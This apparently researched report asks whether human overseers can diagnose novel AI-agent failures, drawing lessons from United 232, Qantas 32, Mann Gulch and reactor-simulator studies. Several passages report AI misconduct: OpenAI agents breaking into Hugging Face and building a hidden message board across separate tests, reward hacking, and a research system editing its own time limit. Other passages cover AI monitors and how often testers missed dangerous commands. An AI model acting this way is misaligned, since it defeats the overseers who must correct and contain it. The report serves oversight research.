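# Can human overseers handle novel AI failures that no procedure anticipated?

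## What counts as a novel AI failure, and what is the overseer expected to do about it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch an AI system so that they can correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Companies promise oversight and laws require it, partly because no one can test an AI system in advance against every situation it will meet. An overseer is a person responsible for noticing, understanding and stopping unwanted behaviour. Some overseers do this for a living, but many are users of the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the person who gives an AI system a task often has to supervise it as well.

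Overseers work largely from procedures, which are responses written in advance for recognised kinds of failure. For example, when a certain alert fires, the overseer revokes a particular password and calls a particular person. A novel failure is one that no procedure describes, so the overseer has to work out what is happening.

Most of the hard cases involve agents. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes an agent as a large language model plus an "action layer". The model turns a person's goal into a plan, and the action layer carries out the plan by running code, editing files or using websites. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the agent's code can access. Many models write reasoning text, called the chain of thought, before they act or answer. The transcript is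 the record of a single agent's run, including its actions and usually its chain of thought.

Reward hacking is completing a task in an unintended way that still earns the score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the old example of a game-playing agent that learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing a boat race. An AI monitor is an AI system that reads another AI's actions or reasoning and flags suspicious cases to people. OpenAI runs one over its internal coding work. According to the trade site IT Brief UK, the monitor reads the full conversation, the chain of thought and the tool calls, and staff see only the interactions that look problematic.

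### Who does the overseeing

The largest group of overseers is users who approve an agent's steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts.

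Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code. The dangerous command was also obvious. The experiment measured whether people were paying attention, which is easier than understanding something new. Users do seem to look more carefully when there is more to judge. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, though people reject plans for many reasons besides safety.

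Since August 2026 the automated check, in effect an AI monitor that can block actions, has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval when the check has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, so the user sees fewer cases, and presumably stranger ones. Experienced users were already moving this way on their own. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step, but interrupted it more often.

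Professional overseers include on-call engineers, who take alerts at any hour and decide whether to shut something down; safety teams, who read what the AI monitors flag; and outside auditors, who usually arrive afterwards and see what the company lets them see. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of a single week.

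### Detection, diagnosis and containment

All these people share three jobs, in different proportions. Detection is noticing that something is wrong. Diagnosis is working out the cause. Containment is preventing further harm, for instance by pausing the agent or revoking its passwords.

An overseer can detect, diagnose or contain a failure without doing all three. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, weeks before the break-in, responders at OpenAI traced an alert to agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. They had detected the problem and partly diagnosed it, but they did not contain it. An overseer can also contain a failure without diagnosing it, by shutting down a misbehaving agent without knowing why it misbehaved. This is often right when stopping the agent causes little disruption,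 but it makes it harder to decide later whether the agent is safe to switch back on.

Official descriptions tend to omit diagnosis. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that flags anomalies and then either halts the agent or escalates to people. According to the paper, the need for it grows with the stakes of an action and with how hard the action is to undo, so a bank transfer calls for more of it than a draft in a sandbox. The definition has no step for working out what the anomaly is, so that task falls to whoever receives the escalation.

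### Skills, rules and knowledge

The standard account of what that person then has to do comes from nuclear power. Jens Rasmussen, who worked at a Danish atomic research laboratory, had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits (Surfing Complexity, *From Rasmussen to Moylan*, 2026). His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) divides the control of a system into three levels, all of which are involved in driving a car.

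Skill-based control keeps the car in its lane. The driver makes constant small steering corrections without conscious attention and could not say exactly how. At this level, the car's position on the road is what Rasmussen called a signal, data about space and time with no further meaning.

Now the temperature gauge climbs into the red. The driver remembers the handbook's instructions to pull over, switch off the engine, let it cool and top up the coolant. This is rule-based control. The gauge reading serves as a sign, meaning that it triggers a stored rule, and the driver can follow that rule without knowing what coolant does.

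Suppose instead that steam is coming from under the bonnet while the needle sits at cold and the heater blows cold air. By the rule, a low needle means that all is well. The driver has to ask what the gauge measures. It measures the temperature at one sensor, which should be sitting in coolant. The heater draws its warmth from the same coolant, so if the coolant has leaked away, both can go cold while the engine overheats. Working this out is knowledge-based control, in which the person states the goal, thinks of possible actions, and tests them by trial or against a mental model (a working picture of how the system behaves and why). The dashboard is the same as before, but the driver now uses the needle as a symbol, which means treating it as evidence in reasoning about the machine. Rasmussen held that the difference generally lies in what the observer intends and expects, not in the form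 of the display.

A novel failure requires the overseer to use knowledge-based control, because no existing rule covers it. But the overseer may not notice this in time. Rules usually leave their goals unstated, and Rasmussen observed that checking progress against the goal while following a rule already requires functional understanding. A person who is only following a procedure may therefore be unable to see that it is the wrong one.

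His evidence for how hard the shift is came from the operators of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. One told Congress that he took a high gauge reading to mean too much water, as the emergency procedure had taught him. The reactor was actually losing water. Another described the crew going through several procedures without finding one that covered the event, and said "we were still trying to determine which procedure to go by". The testimony clearly describes people searching for a procedure that did not exist, though testimony after a disaster is not a controlled experiment.

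### New to whom?

A failure that no written procedure covers can still be familiar to people who study AI failures. Passi and Singh retell a case from 2024, when the company Sakana AI was testing a system that automated scientific research. When experiments exceeded the time limit set by users, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. A procedure for slow experiments is unlikely to cover a system that extends its own time limit. But anyone who had read about reward hacking would have recognised this type of failure and could have added it to the procedure the same day.

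Other failures are new only to the person on duty. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that carelessly passes data between these programming languages can shift every label in a table by one place. Programmers who use both know this mismatch well, but a biologist who has never met it sees code that runs without errors and a graph that looks right. If the laboratory has a page on the problem, the failure is not strictly novel, but someone who doesn't know about the page has to reason through it as if it were. The remedy is training or a colleague who knows about the mismatch.

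When a failure is new to the whole field, there is no such colleague. The closest example of such a failure is probably the OpenAI agents that built a message board across supposedly separate tests. Even then, a team inside the company had noticed message-board activity in May, but the people leading the response in early July were unaware of it.

### Overseeing agents in a fly laboratory

The counting error comes from Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing how well coding agents handle ordinary research tasks. Their account shows people encountering failures they had not foreseen when they designed their checks.

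One task used video of fruit flies under a small light that went on and off. The agent had to compute each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its answer fell within the team's tolerance, and the team at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed how the agent had reached the answer, they found that it had used data from a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The tolerance check could only catch wrong numbers, so finding this failure took people who read the agent's steps and knew why each fly's speed is computed separately.

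Ryo also had a quick test for another task, in which the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. He plotted the front left and front right legs against time. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. In Rasmussen's terms, he was using the plot as a symbol, since the test is based on how flies walk and would catch many errors that nobody had listed. It would miss others, such as labels shifted by a single frame, because the two lines would still alternate.

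Passi and Singh conclude from cases like these that oversight has four components: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and intervention when it fails. They find that builders mostly supply intervention, because a pause button or an approval prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent did. Keeping more records does not solve this problem. They cite a trial in which five cooperating agents produced a log of 90 messages and 7,230 words while answering a trivia question about presidents' birthplaces.

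People can exercise these components before a run, by steering the agent with instructions and limits; during it, by monitoring; and after it, by auditing. The scientists in the laboratory argued at length about steering. A sparse prompt left the agent free to make bad assumptions, while a detailed one risked what Rachel, the project's supervisor, called smuggling in the solution, and required the scientists to spell out every step that might go wrong. That requirement is the weak point of steering for novel failures, because people can't warn an agent about a mistake they haven't thought of.

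This evidence comes from one laboratory, and Passi and Singh do not count how often such failures occurred. But the team's job was to look for the agents' mistakes, and it had the transcripts and expertise to do so. An ordinary user who checked only the final numbers would have approved the one-fly analysis.

### What European law asks

The European Union's AI Act requires oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, these include AI used in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, drawing on the European Commission's guidance, explains that a general-purpose language model can also count as high-risk if its provider does not consistently rule out such uses.

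*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand their capacities and limitations and watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias (relying on a machine's output without checking it), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. "Unexpected performance" is the article's closest reference to novel failure. The article explicitly covers detection and containment, but it only implies diagnosis, through the requirements on understanding and interpretation.

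*Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support those people. They must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep its logs for at least six months.

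Neither article specifies how to measure an overseer's competence, how often to test it, or how to maintain it in someone who seldom has to step in. Mitchell and colleagues complain more broadly that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it. Lawmakers have meanwhile loosened a related duty in Article 4, which used to require firms to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, firms must only "take measures to support" that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The legislators cited the burden on smaller companies, and did not change the competence requirement in Article 26.

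The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, so as of December 2026 the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were originally due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed areas. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those areas and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

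## How have experts coped with emergencies that no procedure covered?

Pilots, firefighters and reactor crews dealt with novel failures long before anyone supervised an AI agent. Investigators have reconstructed some of those emergencies almost minute by minute, and researchers have staged others in simulators, where several crews can face the same failure.

### United Airlines 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner carrying 296 people broke apart at cruising height. DC-10 pilots move the control surfaces on the wings and tail by hydraulic pressure. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems, any one of which was enough to fly it, but no manual backup. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the engine failure disabled all three systems. The manufacturer, the regulator and the airline had considered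 this so unlikely that they saw no need for a procedure. The crew had practised losing two systems at most.

The crew started with the engine shutdown checklist. Partway through, the flight engineer saw that the gauges for hydraulic pressure and fluid read zero. The first officer said he could not control the aircraft, which was descending in a right turn. The captain tried his own controls, got no response, and reduced power on the left engine. The wings began to level, so the crew could still steer roughly with the two remaining engines. They also tried a standard remedy for lost pressure, a small wind-driven generator that powers a backup pump, but it made no difference.

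The airline's maintenance base in San Francisco had no instructions beyond what the crew already knew. Eighteen minutes after first speaking with the crew, the base radioed that its engineers were still assembling. An off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger was more useful. The captain sent him to inspect the wings through the cabin windows and then put him in charge of the throttles.

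Flying this way was extremely hard. When its tail surfaces are stuck, a DC-10 keeps returning to one speed, at which lift equals weight. If it slows below that speed, lift falls, and the aircraft sinks and speeds up. It then passes that speed, gains lift, climbs and slows again. Each cycle lasts about a minute. Small, well-timed power changes can damp the swings. But the instructor also had to run the two engines at different settings, one hand on each throttle, because the aircraft kept pulling to the right. A power change could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect, so he had to anticipate errors and correct them early.

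Forty-four minutes after the engine failed, the crew reached a runway at Sioux City, Iowa, flying fast and sinking at about 1,600 feet per minute. The right wing dropped just before touchdown and the aircraft broke up. The crash killed 112 people, one of them a month later, and 184 survived.

The crew did not know that a hidden flaw had cracked a disk in the failed engine. They could act anyway because they knew that all three hydraulic systems had lost their fluid and that two engines still produced thrust.

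The NTSB later asked DC-10 captains, instructors and test pilots to fly the same failure in a simulator, to test whether airlines could teach the manoeuvre. The pilots could control speed, direction, touchdown point or rate of descent separately, but controlling all four at once was virtually impossible. The investigators called landing at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event" and concluded that no crew could have landed the aircraft successfully on a runway. They also judged that this crew had greatly exceeded reasonable expectations, and partly credited the airline's decade of training in cockpit teamwork.

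### Qantas 32

The crew of Qantas flight 32 had too many procedures rather than none. On 4 November 2010, their Airbus A380 had just left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board when they heard two bangs. A turbine disc in the inner left engine had burst. Fragments went through the wing and a fuel tank and damaged about 650 wires. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), lists faults in the hydraulics, electrics, flight controls, brakes, fuel system and engine controls. The damage exceeded the predictions for a burst engine in official guidance for aircraft designers.

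An A380's monitoring system displays a message for each fault it detects, along with the steps the crew should take. The system was now displaying a huge number of messages. The crew considered returning at once, climbing, or circling. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they chose to circle near the airport while they worked through the messages, and they kept reviewing that choice. They told air traffic control they would need about 30 minutes, but the work took about 50.

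Five pilots were in the cockpit because two check captains were there for a training exercise. The captain flew the aircraft and the first officer worked through the messages, which left others free to investigate. The second officer went into the cabin, where a Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out the picture from the tail camera, which showed fuel leaking from the left wing.

This affected how the crew treated the procedures. Early on, they had begun a fuel transfer that was part of the engine-failure procedure. When more messages about the fuel system appeared, they decided not to transfer any more fuel because they could not be sure the system was intact.

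They also had trouble with the computer program that calculates landing distance. The extra pilots entered nine failed systems and the aircraft's maximum landing weight, and the program gave no result. When they entered the actual weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, it calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare, even though a heavier aircraft should need more runway. This happened because the program added a safety margin for each failed system when the weight was at or below the maximum, but only one margin in total when the weight was above it. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. Airbus later calculated that full braking would have left about 1,700 metres.

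Before committing to the landing, the captain switched off the autopilot and tested how the aircraft handled. The crew repeated these checks each time they changed its configuration for the approach. The tests gave them evidence about the aircraft that did not depend on damaged wiring or a program's assumptions.

The emergency continued on the ground. The outer left engine would not shut down, fuel was leaking, and the brakes on one set of wheels had reached 900°C. The crew kept the passengers on board, with staff at the doors ready to release the escape slides, while firefighters covered the fuel with foam. The passengers then left by stairs on the right side. About three hours after landing, firefighters stopped the engine by pumping foam into it. No one on board was hurt.

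The ATSB concluded that the Qantas 32 crew had acted "in accordance with standard operating procedures and practices", so they were only partly improvising. They used their judgement mainly to gain time, to decide when a procedure had become risky, and to check the aircraft's condition for themselves.

### Mann Gulch

The Mann Gulch fire shows what can happen when only one person understands the situation. On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute in) landed near a small wildfire in Montana, where a local ranger joined them. Their only radio broke on landing. Weick (1993) writes in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* that the crew expected a "10:00 fire", one they would surround by ten the next morning.

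At about 5:45 p.m. the foreman, Wag Dodge, was leading the men down towards the river when he saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and blocked their way. He turned them round and led them uphill. Rothermel (1993), in *Mann Gulch Fire*, reconstructed the chase for the US Forest Service from survivors' accounts, the terrain and mathematical models of how fire spreads. As the trees thinned out into dry grass, the fire sped up to somewhere between 360 and 610 feet per minute, while the men's top speed was about 360. At about 5:53, when the fire was roughly a minute behind them, Dodge told the men to drop their heavy tools.

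Two minutes later Dodge stopped and set fire to the grass in front of him. He meant to burn off a patch so the main fire would have no fuel there, and then lie down in the ashes. Rothermel estimated that the main fire was then 15 to 30 seconds away. According to the encyclopaedia article *Mann Gulch Fire*, Dodge told the review board that he had never heard of anyone setting such a fire, and that it had just seemed "logical". This was what Rasmussen called knowledge-based control, because Dodge worked out his response from what a fire needs to burn.

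Dodge shouted to the others to join him, but none did. He survived in the ashes. Two men escaped through a gap in the rocks at the top of the ridge, and thirteen died. The review board believed that Dodge's fire would have saved them.

Weick argues that the crew had stopped functioning as a crew. Earlier, Dodge had left his deputy in charge for a while, the line had stretched out, and the men were unsure who was leading. They had also seen reassuring signs, such as Dodge eating supper and a colleague taking photographs. In Weick's account, when Dodge told them to throw away their tools, they lost their identity as firefighters and with it their reason to obey a foreman, so his order to walk into a fire made no sense to them.

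This account has greatly influenced the study of organisations, but the evidence for it is thin. Weick relied on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*, and Maclean began his research almost three decades after the fire, when Dodge was long dead. No one can know what the thirteen men were thinking. The blog post *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015) questions whether Weick's empirical analysis is right, given how much theory and advice now rests on it. A simpler explanation would also fit, which is that the men had less than half a minute, in deafening noise, to understand an idea that was new to all of them. On either account, Dodge's understanding could not help the men because they had no time to follow his reasoning and did not trust him enough to act without it.

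Dodge's fire might even have done harm. According to Wildfire Today, Maclean asked Rothermel whether it had overtaken Dodge's own men.

The Forest Service later turned the improvisation into a procedure, and Weick lists the escape fire among the tactics that crews now know. Rothermel compares Mann Gulch with a 1985 fire that trapped 73 firefighters, who all escaped injury by using modern safety techniques. But preparation has not removed the danger. *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill* (Parrish, Clark and Holloway, 2020) studies a 2013 disaster in Arizona that killed 19 firefighters.

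### Reactor crews in simulators

Nuclear control rooms are a good place to study the same problem under controlled conditions, because their operators follow detailed written procedures and train in full-scale simulators. *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) describes an early American study in which Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994, NUREG/CR-6208) put operators through simulated emergencies designed to be mentally demanding. Even with procedures, the operators had to work out what was happening and plan responses to the parts that the procedures did not fully address. The study did not focus on how closely crews followed the procedures or whether departing from them helped.

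Massaiu, who had worked on three studies at a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway, used them to examine that question. Fourteen Swedish crews took part in one of the studies. Its "base-case" scenarios were familiar emergencies from training, with a single initial fault, and the "complex-case" versions added further faults. Outside analysts had tried to predict what the crews would do, and many assumed the crews would follow the procedures strictly. That assumption was fairly accurate in the base cases but not in the complex ones.

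One complex case involved a broken tube in a steam generator, where thin tubes separate radioactive reactor water from the clean water that becomes steam. A radiation alarm normally reveals the leak, and the procedures rely on that alarm to direct the crew to the right instructions. The researchers removed the radiation signal, so a crew following the procedures literally would not reach the right ones in time. Nine of the fourteen crews worked out what had happened and went to those instructions anyway. Across the complex cases, most crews that made such decisions succeeded, while those that followed the procedures literally usually ran out of time.

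The scenario came from a real event at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona in 1993. A tube broke, and twice the radiation monitors were not in alarm when the crew reached the step that checked them. Their training had discouraged them from going back to repeat that step. They eventually realised what was wrong and found another way through the procedures.

Some in the industry attributed the Swedish result to a relaxed local attitude to rules. The researchers therefore tested five American crews, whose industry is known for strict compliance. In one scenario, reactor coolant leaked from a place that the procedures didn't explain how to isolate. Two crews did nothing to find and stop the leak beyond following the procedures. One of these was so reluctant to act without written authority that it leafed back and forth through the procedures to justify switching off some heaters that other crews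 simply switched off.

The differences grew as the emergencies went on. In another scenario, the reactor lost its normal means of removing heat. The two strictest crews relied on emergency water injection for 137 and 118 minutes, compared with 57, 96 and 73 minutes for the others. Only those two cooled the reactor so quickly that they put its pressure vessel at risk. Written guidance tends to be most detailed for the early part of an emergency, and simulator training often stops after about an hour.

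These comparisons are suggestive, but five crews is a small sample, and the researchers deliberately wrote scenarios in which following procedures literally would cause trouble. Massaiu also observes that weaker crews often fall back on following procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them, so strictness may be partly a sign of poor performance as well as a cause.

In the third study, researchers counted every deliberate action six Swedish crews took that the current procedure step did not call for, and judged its effect on safety. About 60% of these actions helped. Crews with better overall ratings departed from the procedures no more often than the others, but their departures were more likely to work. The poor decisions came from gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in different kinds of accident.

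A Swiss study adds little so far. Kleindienst, Brüngger and colleagues, in *Adaptive Team Behaviors for Coping with Unexpected and Unknown Situations*, filmed eight teams of four to seven operators during their annual simulator training. Neither of the two scenarios could be solved with standard procedures alone. They wanted to see how teams build a shared picture of a problem, but they describe their results as exploratory because the sample was small and much of the data had yet to be coded.

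### What improvisation depends on

*Organizational Learning From Hidden Improvisation* (Macpherson, Breslin and Akinci, 2021) defines improvisation as a deliberate break with established procedure to solve an immediate problem in unclear circumstances with the resources at hand. This definition excludes mistakes and plans drawn up at leisure.

Experts rarely start from nothing. *The Model of Resilience in Situation* (Le Bot, De la Garza and Baudard, 2018) drew on simulator observations at the French electricity company EDF and found that crews alternate between applying rules and revising them. When crews revise, they usually reuse something that already exists, such as an imprecise procedure that they correct for the case at hand. At Palo Verde, the crew thought to use an existing set of instructions that the official route had not led them to.

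Knowledge of the system seems to matter most, because people can use it to predict what an untried action will do. Dodge knew that burnt grass cannot burn again. Le Bot and colleagues treat training and expertise as part of the preparation that makes later adaptation possible. The 60% success rate at Halden suggests that people can fail when that knowledge is patchy.

Time is almost as important. The Qantas crew could circle for nearly an hour because their aircraft could still fly. The United 232 crew had to control their aircraft while still working out how. An AI overseer who can safely pause an agent is in a position closer to that of the Qantas crew. If stopping the agent would itself cause damage, or if the agent has already copied data elsewhere, the overseer has less time to think.

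People also need materials and labour to carry out an improvised plan. The Fukushima Daini nuclear plant lost power after the tsunami of March 2011, but its staff applied the emergency procedures flexibly and brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown. *Operators' Improvisation in Complex Technological Systems* (Meshkati, 2016) reports that about 200 people laid nine kilometres of temporary cable within a day, a job that would normally take 20 people more than a month.

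Whether a group acts on one person's idea depends on how its members communicate. On United 232, the captain accepted a stranger's help within minutes and told him plainly that the crew had no controls. Macpherson and colleagues cite earlier research finding that firefighters coped better with the unexpected when team members could voice doubts and commanders asked for them. The crew at Mann Gulch lacked the time and trust for such an exchange.

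Finally, people need permission to depart from the plan. British fire services formally allow crews to adapt when a situation is changing quickly. But Macpherson and colleagues interviewed 59 firefighters in one large service about 34 incidents and found that most improvisation stayed hidden, because crews feared censure and kept it to themselves or dealt with it locally. Senior staff tended to hear of it only when it was frequent, large in scale or tied to other rule-breaking. Whether the service then learned anything depended a good deal on whether the crew trusted a middle manager enough to explain honestly what they had done. An organisation that punishes every departure therefore loses information it needs to improve its procedures.

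### Are rescue stories good evidence?

Famous rescues are a biased sample because people retell the ones that many survived. Survival also makes the crew's actions look wiser, while a similar improvisation that kills everyone may be recorded as an error. The simulator runs after United 232 help to correct for this by showing how other attempts at the landing might have ended. If the outcome was close to random even for test pilots, the survivors were partly lucky. Both airliners were also lucky to have experienced pilots on board who were not part of the normal crew.

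Hidden improvisation distorts the sample in the other direction. If crews conceal small departures from procedure that work, investigators will mostly see the ones that ended in disaster. So accident reports cannot show how often improvisation succeeds. The Halden figure of 60% is a better estimate because researchers counted every departure they saw, but it comes from six trained crews in a simulator.

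Some improvisation makes things worse. Le Bot and colleagues cite Chernobyl, where staff took unsafe initiatives during a test that had not gone as expected. Macpherson and colleagues mention the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, which sank after its captain improvised in a way that endangered his passengers. An improvised action can also surprise colleagues who are relying on everyone else to follow the plan.

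The case for strict procedures rests on those risks. After the Three Mile Island accident, one of the plant's operators argued that no one in his job should face a situation that an engineer had not analysed first. The industry responded with "symptom-based" procedures, which tell operators how to act on readings such as pressure and temperature without first identifying the cause. In the strongest version of the argument, as Massaiu sets it out, strict compliance may be slow or clumsy in an unusual event but will still prevent damage to the reactor core, whereas operators who act on their own initiative could cause it if they are wrong.

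Symptom-based procedures can therefore cover some failures that nobody foresaw. For an AI overseer, the nearest equivalent would be a rule to pause an agent and revoke its passwords whenever it contacts a system outside its task, whatever the reason. Such a rule works only if the symptom appears. The operators at Palo Verde had a symptom-based procedure, but an alarm it relied on was missing.

According to the simulator studies, even following procedures takes judgement in a complex event. Someone has to decide whether a reading is believable, whether a condition has been met, and what a step is for. One American crew at Halden sent staff to measure radiation in a sampling line but did not open the valves that let water into it, because they were waiting for the exact condition written in the procedure. They then forgot about the valves and lost a chance to correct their diagnosis.

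Constant practice at following procedures may also weaken this kind of judgement. *Human capability to cope with unexpected events* (Paries and Somvang, 2017), a review for Sweden's nuclear regulator, concludes that the more people train to follow set patterns, the more an unexpected event may unsettle them. Massaiu does not claim to settle whether autonomous decisions make plants safer overall, and the numbers are not enough to settle it.

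American nuclear plants tried to combine written procedures with independent thinking. After Three Mile Island, they added to each shift a technical adviser who was supposed to give the crew a separate expert view of what was going wrong. According to Massaiu, these advisers often end up helping the crew comply with the procedures instead.

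## How does an expert diagnose a fault never seen before?

Whether an adviser can see what the rest of a crew has missed, with a reactor or an AI agent, depends on how people work out what is wrong with a system. Much of the research on this began with studies of firefighters.

### Recognition

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about more than 30 difficult incidents. The commanders had made most of their decisions in under a minute. Klein reported in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* that in over 80% of cases, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and did what usually works in it. Klein had expected to find commanders weighing one option against another, but fewer than 12% of cases showed signs of this.

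Klein called this recognition-primed decision making, and *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) describes three forms of it. In the simplest, the commander recognizes the kind of fire and so has a sense of what will happen next, what is worth attempting, how to do it, and which cues (observable signs of a system's state) to watch. In the second, the commander recognizes the situation, but the usual response might not suit it. The commander then imagines carrying out that response, fixes any weaknesses, and turns to another response only if a weakness can't be fixed. In the third, there is no clear match because the evidence is ambiguous or something unexpected happens. The commander then has to build a story that explains the evidence, and may have to compare several.

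Recognition can give experts a good first option. Klein's team showed four chess positions to 16 skilled players and noted the first move each player mentioned for each position. Grandmasters had judged only 20 of the 124 legal moves worth playing, yet 41 of the 64 first moves were among those 20.

But recognition alone can't diagnose a new fault, because nothing in memory matches it. A near match is more dangerous than no match. The operator who misread the gauge at Three Mile Island had recognised the wrong pattern. A new fault calls for story-building, which is more or less what Rasmussen called knowledge-based control, and Klein's model includes little about how people build the story or when they give it up. The evidence for the model also comes largely from interviews, and Klein acknowledges that people may misremember or distort their own reasoning.

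### Frames

Klein's company later spent three years studying that gap for the US Army. In *FOCUS* (2007), Sieck, Klein and colleagues call a person's current explanation a frame. The frame determines which cues the person notices and what they seem to mean, and the cues influence which frame the person adopts. One or two early cues usually anchor the first frame, so misleading early cues can do lasting damage to the diagnosis.

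According to this account, people do six things with frames, and one of the army's cases illustrates most of them. In 2002, American forces in Afghanistan learned that a provincial governor had been meeting their enemies. Most officers already believed Afghan officials were corrupt, and they concluded he was hostile. The major who dealt with local leaders looked further and found that the governor had no military past, no part in the drug trade and no obvious need for money. The major decided that the governor was friendly and didn't realise how the meetings looked. Sieck and colleagues call filling in an explanation like this "elaborating a frame".

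The governor then met with the enemy a second time and was absent for two or three weeks. The major began to question his frame and compare it with the hostile one. The absence turned out to have a good reason, and the governor told a junior officer that he would keep meeting everyone with a stake in the region. That was close to the explanation the major finally accepted, but his unit gave it little weight because the officer who heard it was junior. People preserve a frame by explaining away evidence in this way.

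The major and a senior officer did not meet the governor until late August, two months after the first report. The governor listed everyone he had been seeing except the enemies. The major took the omission as a hint that the governor knew exactly what worried them, and concluded that the governor was trying to improve relations between the factions. The major had now reframed the case, and saw the same meetings as evidence of diplomacy. The remaining activity is seeking a frame, in which people who have no explanation at all collect evidence until they think of one.

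The major changed his mind only after several surprises, which seems typical. But the story relies on his own memory. Sieck and colleagues treat his last frame as correct, though an omission that supports a theory so neatly might be an example of explaining evidence away.

They also doubt that anyone holds a complete mental model of a complex system. Even experts seem to build a model when they need it, from rules of thumb and pieces of local cause and effect. Experts know more of these pieces than novices, but both make sense of a situation in much the same way.

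Experienced people did stand out in the questions they asked. In one experiment, 60 people read about a real problem in Kosovo, where American troops escorted Serb students to college by bus. After the army replaced the armoured escorts with aerial surveillance and a guard, the number of riders fell from between 60 and 80 a day to 10. The students' mothers had stopped them from travelling, but officers at the time had assumed that the students decided for themselves. Only 4% of the trained novices asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 23% of people with field experience and two of the four experts. Just three of the 60 thought of the family, and experience made no difference to that, but the participants had nobody in Kosovo to ask.

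### Fixation

Fixation means keeping an interpretation of a situation after the evidence contradicts it. Anaesthetists have studied it closely because their patients can deteriorate within minutes. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2019) divides fixation errors into considering only one diagnosis, considering every diagnosis except the right one, and assuming that nothing is really wrong.

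A person can also fixate on a procedure. Massaiu's *Naturalistic decision making in process control* (2018) describes reactor crews that notice something odd, begin to discuss it and then go back to following the steps literally, which he calls "persistent narrowing". The further such a crew falls behind events, the harder it becomes for them to consider the plant as a whole. Massaiu and a colleague analysed 74 decisions by four crews that had struggled with a simulated tube rupture. Almost every time a crew moved to the wrong procedure, it was in a state of persistent narrowing and the written guidance left room for judgement.

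Experience may not offer much protection against fixation. In an experiment that used the Afghan governor's case, people with field experience considered an average of 1.4 explanations, compared with 0.8 for trained novices, and they questioned the evidence against him more often than laypeople did. But across the army experiments, more experienced people also tended to feel more certain about ambiguous cases. Sieck and colleagues call the evidence on whether experts fixate less "quite mixed".

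A change of goal does seem to help people revise a frame. Sieck and colleagues cite an experiment by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who asked people to discover how genes control other genes and started them off with a wrong hypothesis. Those who kept looking for support for it never found the mechanism, while those who set out to explain the results that didn't fit tended to find it.

### The blocked breathing tube

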